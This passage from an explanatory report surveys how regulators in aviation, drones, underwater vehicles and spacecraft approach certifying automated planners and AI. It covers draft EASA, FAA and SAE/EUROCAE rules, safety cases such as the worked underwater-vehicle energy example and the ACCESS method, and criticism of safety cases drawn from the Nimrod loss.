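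ACAS X largely avoids these difficulties because its table is fixed, it has few advisories, and a lookup takes a predictable amount of time. Another solution is run-time assurance, in which an independent monitor prevents a complex part from causing a dangerous failure. ARP4754B, the guidance for designing whole aircraft systems, can then allow a lower assurance level for the complex part, so developers can concentrate their most expensive work on the monitor.

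### New rules for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the FAA, and a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are each working to adapt these methods to AI.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Covers machine-learned parts | Covers planners that search a hand-written model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's draft rules (NPA 2025-07) | Proposal | Yes | Probably not yet |
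| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, not binding | Yes | Yes |
| SAE and EUROCAE's ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Some | No |
| FAA's AI safety assurance roadmap | Published plan, not binding | Yes | Not specifically |

EASA's definition of AI is broad enough to include planners. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "search and optimisation methods" among what the agency calls logic- and knowledge-based approaches, also known as symbolic AI. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to these approaches and to operations with no person present.

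mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of that document, explains that EASA treats such systems differently from ordinary programs because they draw their own inferences instead of following rules written in code. Developers would have to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative. They would also define the conditions the system can handle, instead of tracing each output to a requirement. This comes closest to addressing the domain model problem, but completeness will be hard to show for the same reason that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete.

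The draft rules date from November 2025, before this extension, and focus on machine learning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the rules initially limit how critical an AI system may be and do not allow it to learn during operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each part of aviation.

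SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is narrower. It limits the standard's first issue to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and to models that stop learning before use. It also excludes anything above Level C. The neural networks that researchers trained to replace the ACAS X table for large drones used supervised learning. But the standard would probably not cover them, because the FAA counts a missing collision advisory as a hazardous failure, which corresponds to Level B. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, and lists a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

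The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is mainly about systems that learn their task instead of following a design. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Existing safety requirements and methods apply except where they prove inadequate, so a planner with a hand-written model still counts as ordinary software.

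The roadmap also describes ACAS X as the product of machine learning. That is a loose use of the term, because engineers wrote the model and the costs, and a computer then calculated the table from them. The label has regulatory consequences. Under the SAE and EUROCAE draft, for example, it would determine whether the new standard applies to a system.

### Permission in other settings

Outside the cockpit, regulators usually examine an operation or a change as a whole, and may never look closely at the planner.

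| Setting | Who decides | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic systems, EU | The service provider; the authority may review its assessment | The change, including equipment, procedures and staff |
| Air traffic systems, US | The FAA, which also runs the system | The risks of the change |
| Drones, EU | National aviation authorities | Risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft |
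| Drones, US | The FAA | The operator's case for a waiver or exemption |
| Underwater vehicles | Mostly the owner and insurer | Whatever evidence they choose |
| Spacecraft | Mostly the mission owner | Whatever evidence the owner chooses |

An air traffic provider has to show that a change will be acceptably safe before introducing it. The lawmakers who questioned SMART asked whether the FAA had completed its own version of this assessment.

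Most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace these waivers for routine flights below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (AIN, *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line*, 2026). The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and has until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule. The final rule was still under White House review on December 3 (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

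Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. Exceptions include aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas. Where the rule applies, a drone's planner could expect the crewed aircraft to move aside, but the pilot may not see a small drone in time. After objections, the FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January. The Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

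At sea, the International Maritime Organization has been developing a code for autonomous ships. It planned a voluntary version for May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032. The code is meant for cargo ships under the main international safety treaty, SOLAS, so it doesn't cover a survey vehicle a few meters long. Owners of underwater vehicles answer mainly to their insurers, and to coastal states when they work in those states' waters.

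Spacecraft operators need licenses for launch and radio use, and US regulators also ask how operators will limit debris. None of these licenses certifies the planner. The spacecraft's owner decides how much evidence is enough, so Earth Observing-1's team could accept losing some images to gain experience.

### A safety case for one dive

Where no standard lists what to check, developers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, report that regulators increasingly require safety cases in aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defense.

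For the underwater vehicle whose battery holds 10 units, the main claim is that during surveys of one bay, it always keeps enough energy to return to the ship. The argument is that this holds if the plan leaves enough energy for the return, the figure for how much energy the return takes is right, and the vehicle turns back in time.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every plan leaves at least 2.4 units for the return | A validator checks each plan, including those made underwater |
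| The return never uses more than 2.4 units | Logs of 40 dives, with a maximum of 2.4 |
| The executive sends the vehicle home before less than 2.4 units remain | Model checking of the executive; sea trials |
| *Assumption:* opposing currents are no stronger than on the logged dives | None |

The logs are limited evidence that the next dive will use no more than 2.4 units. Even if none of 40 comparable dives exceeded that amount, the chance that the next one does could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit below 1% would take about 300 comparable dives, all within 2.4 units.

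The assumption about currents is the part most likely to fail. Suppose the vehicle travels at 1.5 m/s through the water and needs 2 units to return when there is no current. Against a current of *c* m/s, it needs

$$E=2\times\frac{1.5}{1.5-c}$$

In a current of 0.25 m/s, the return takes 2.4 units of energy, the maximum in the logs. At 0.5 m/s, it takes 3 units. The evidence in the table would still be accurate, but the vehicle could run out of energy on the way back. The team could limit the claim to days with weak currents, or have the vehicle measure the current and turn back earlier.

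Model checking is a popular source of evidence. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) found that 130 of 181 papers on mathematical verification of robots used it. They also warn that such results may not match what regulators expect. A proof about a model cannot establish that the model resembles the real machine, so a safety case can help by explaining why it does.

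### The ACCESS example

Wei and colleagues applied their method, ACCESS, to an untethered underwater vehicle for jobs such as checking the corrosion protection of oil and gas structures. A component called the Last Response Engine provides another form of run-time assurance. It sits between the operator (a person or a navigation system) and the autopilot, and steers the vehicle away from obstacles and forbidden zones. The autopilot takes instructions only from this engine.

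The safety case has five modules. One covers the whole vehicle and relies on the other four, which cover the hardware platform, the operator, the Last Response Engine and the autopilot. The Last Response Engine module also relies on the platform and autopilot modules, because a correct order to turn away has no effect if the autopilot doesn't carry it out.

The team's software, ACME, automates several kinds of checking:

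- It links each piece of evidence to the original file, such as a design model or a spreadsheet, and runs a test on it. A test might check whether a listed failure rate is below the limit.
- It sends mathematical proofs to a program called Isabelle, which checks them, and marks any that fail.
- It translates the safety case into a formal language so that Isabelle can check its logical structure.
- When an engineer changes a design file, it identifies the parts of the safety case that the change affects.
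- It can recheck selected claims and assumptions during operation using live data, without taking control of the vehicle.

The last function could help with the assumption about currents. If the vehicle measured a current of 0.5 m/s, the software could report that the claim about energy no longer held, and the vehicle's own controls could respond.

People still have to write the claims, choose the evidence and think of the assumptions. ACME could not check the assumption about currents if nobody had written it down. The example is also the developers' own demonstration, with some details left out for confidentiality, so it is weak evidence that the method would make other vehicles safer.

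### Justifying a decision already made

A team usually writes a safety case to get permission to operate. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence.

The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

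Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, focusing them on risks, and calling them "risk cases". Defenders of safety cases also point out that a written argument gives critics something specific to attack, while a completed checklist can hide the same bias. Wei and colleagues call for independent evaluation and for different teams to build and verify the behavioral models.

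The reply is convincing only if reviewers have the time to look for counterexamples and the authority to stop the operation. Automatic checks don't replace reviewers, because a biased argument can be logically flawless. For the underwater vehicle, a reviewer should ask how strong a current would have to be to make the main claim false, and whether anyone has measured the currents in that bay. Work on the safety case also has to start early. One written in the Remote Agent's last months before flight, when there was no time to repeat the tests, could have done little except justify the software as it stood.
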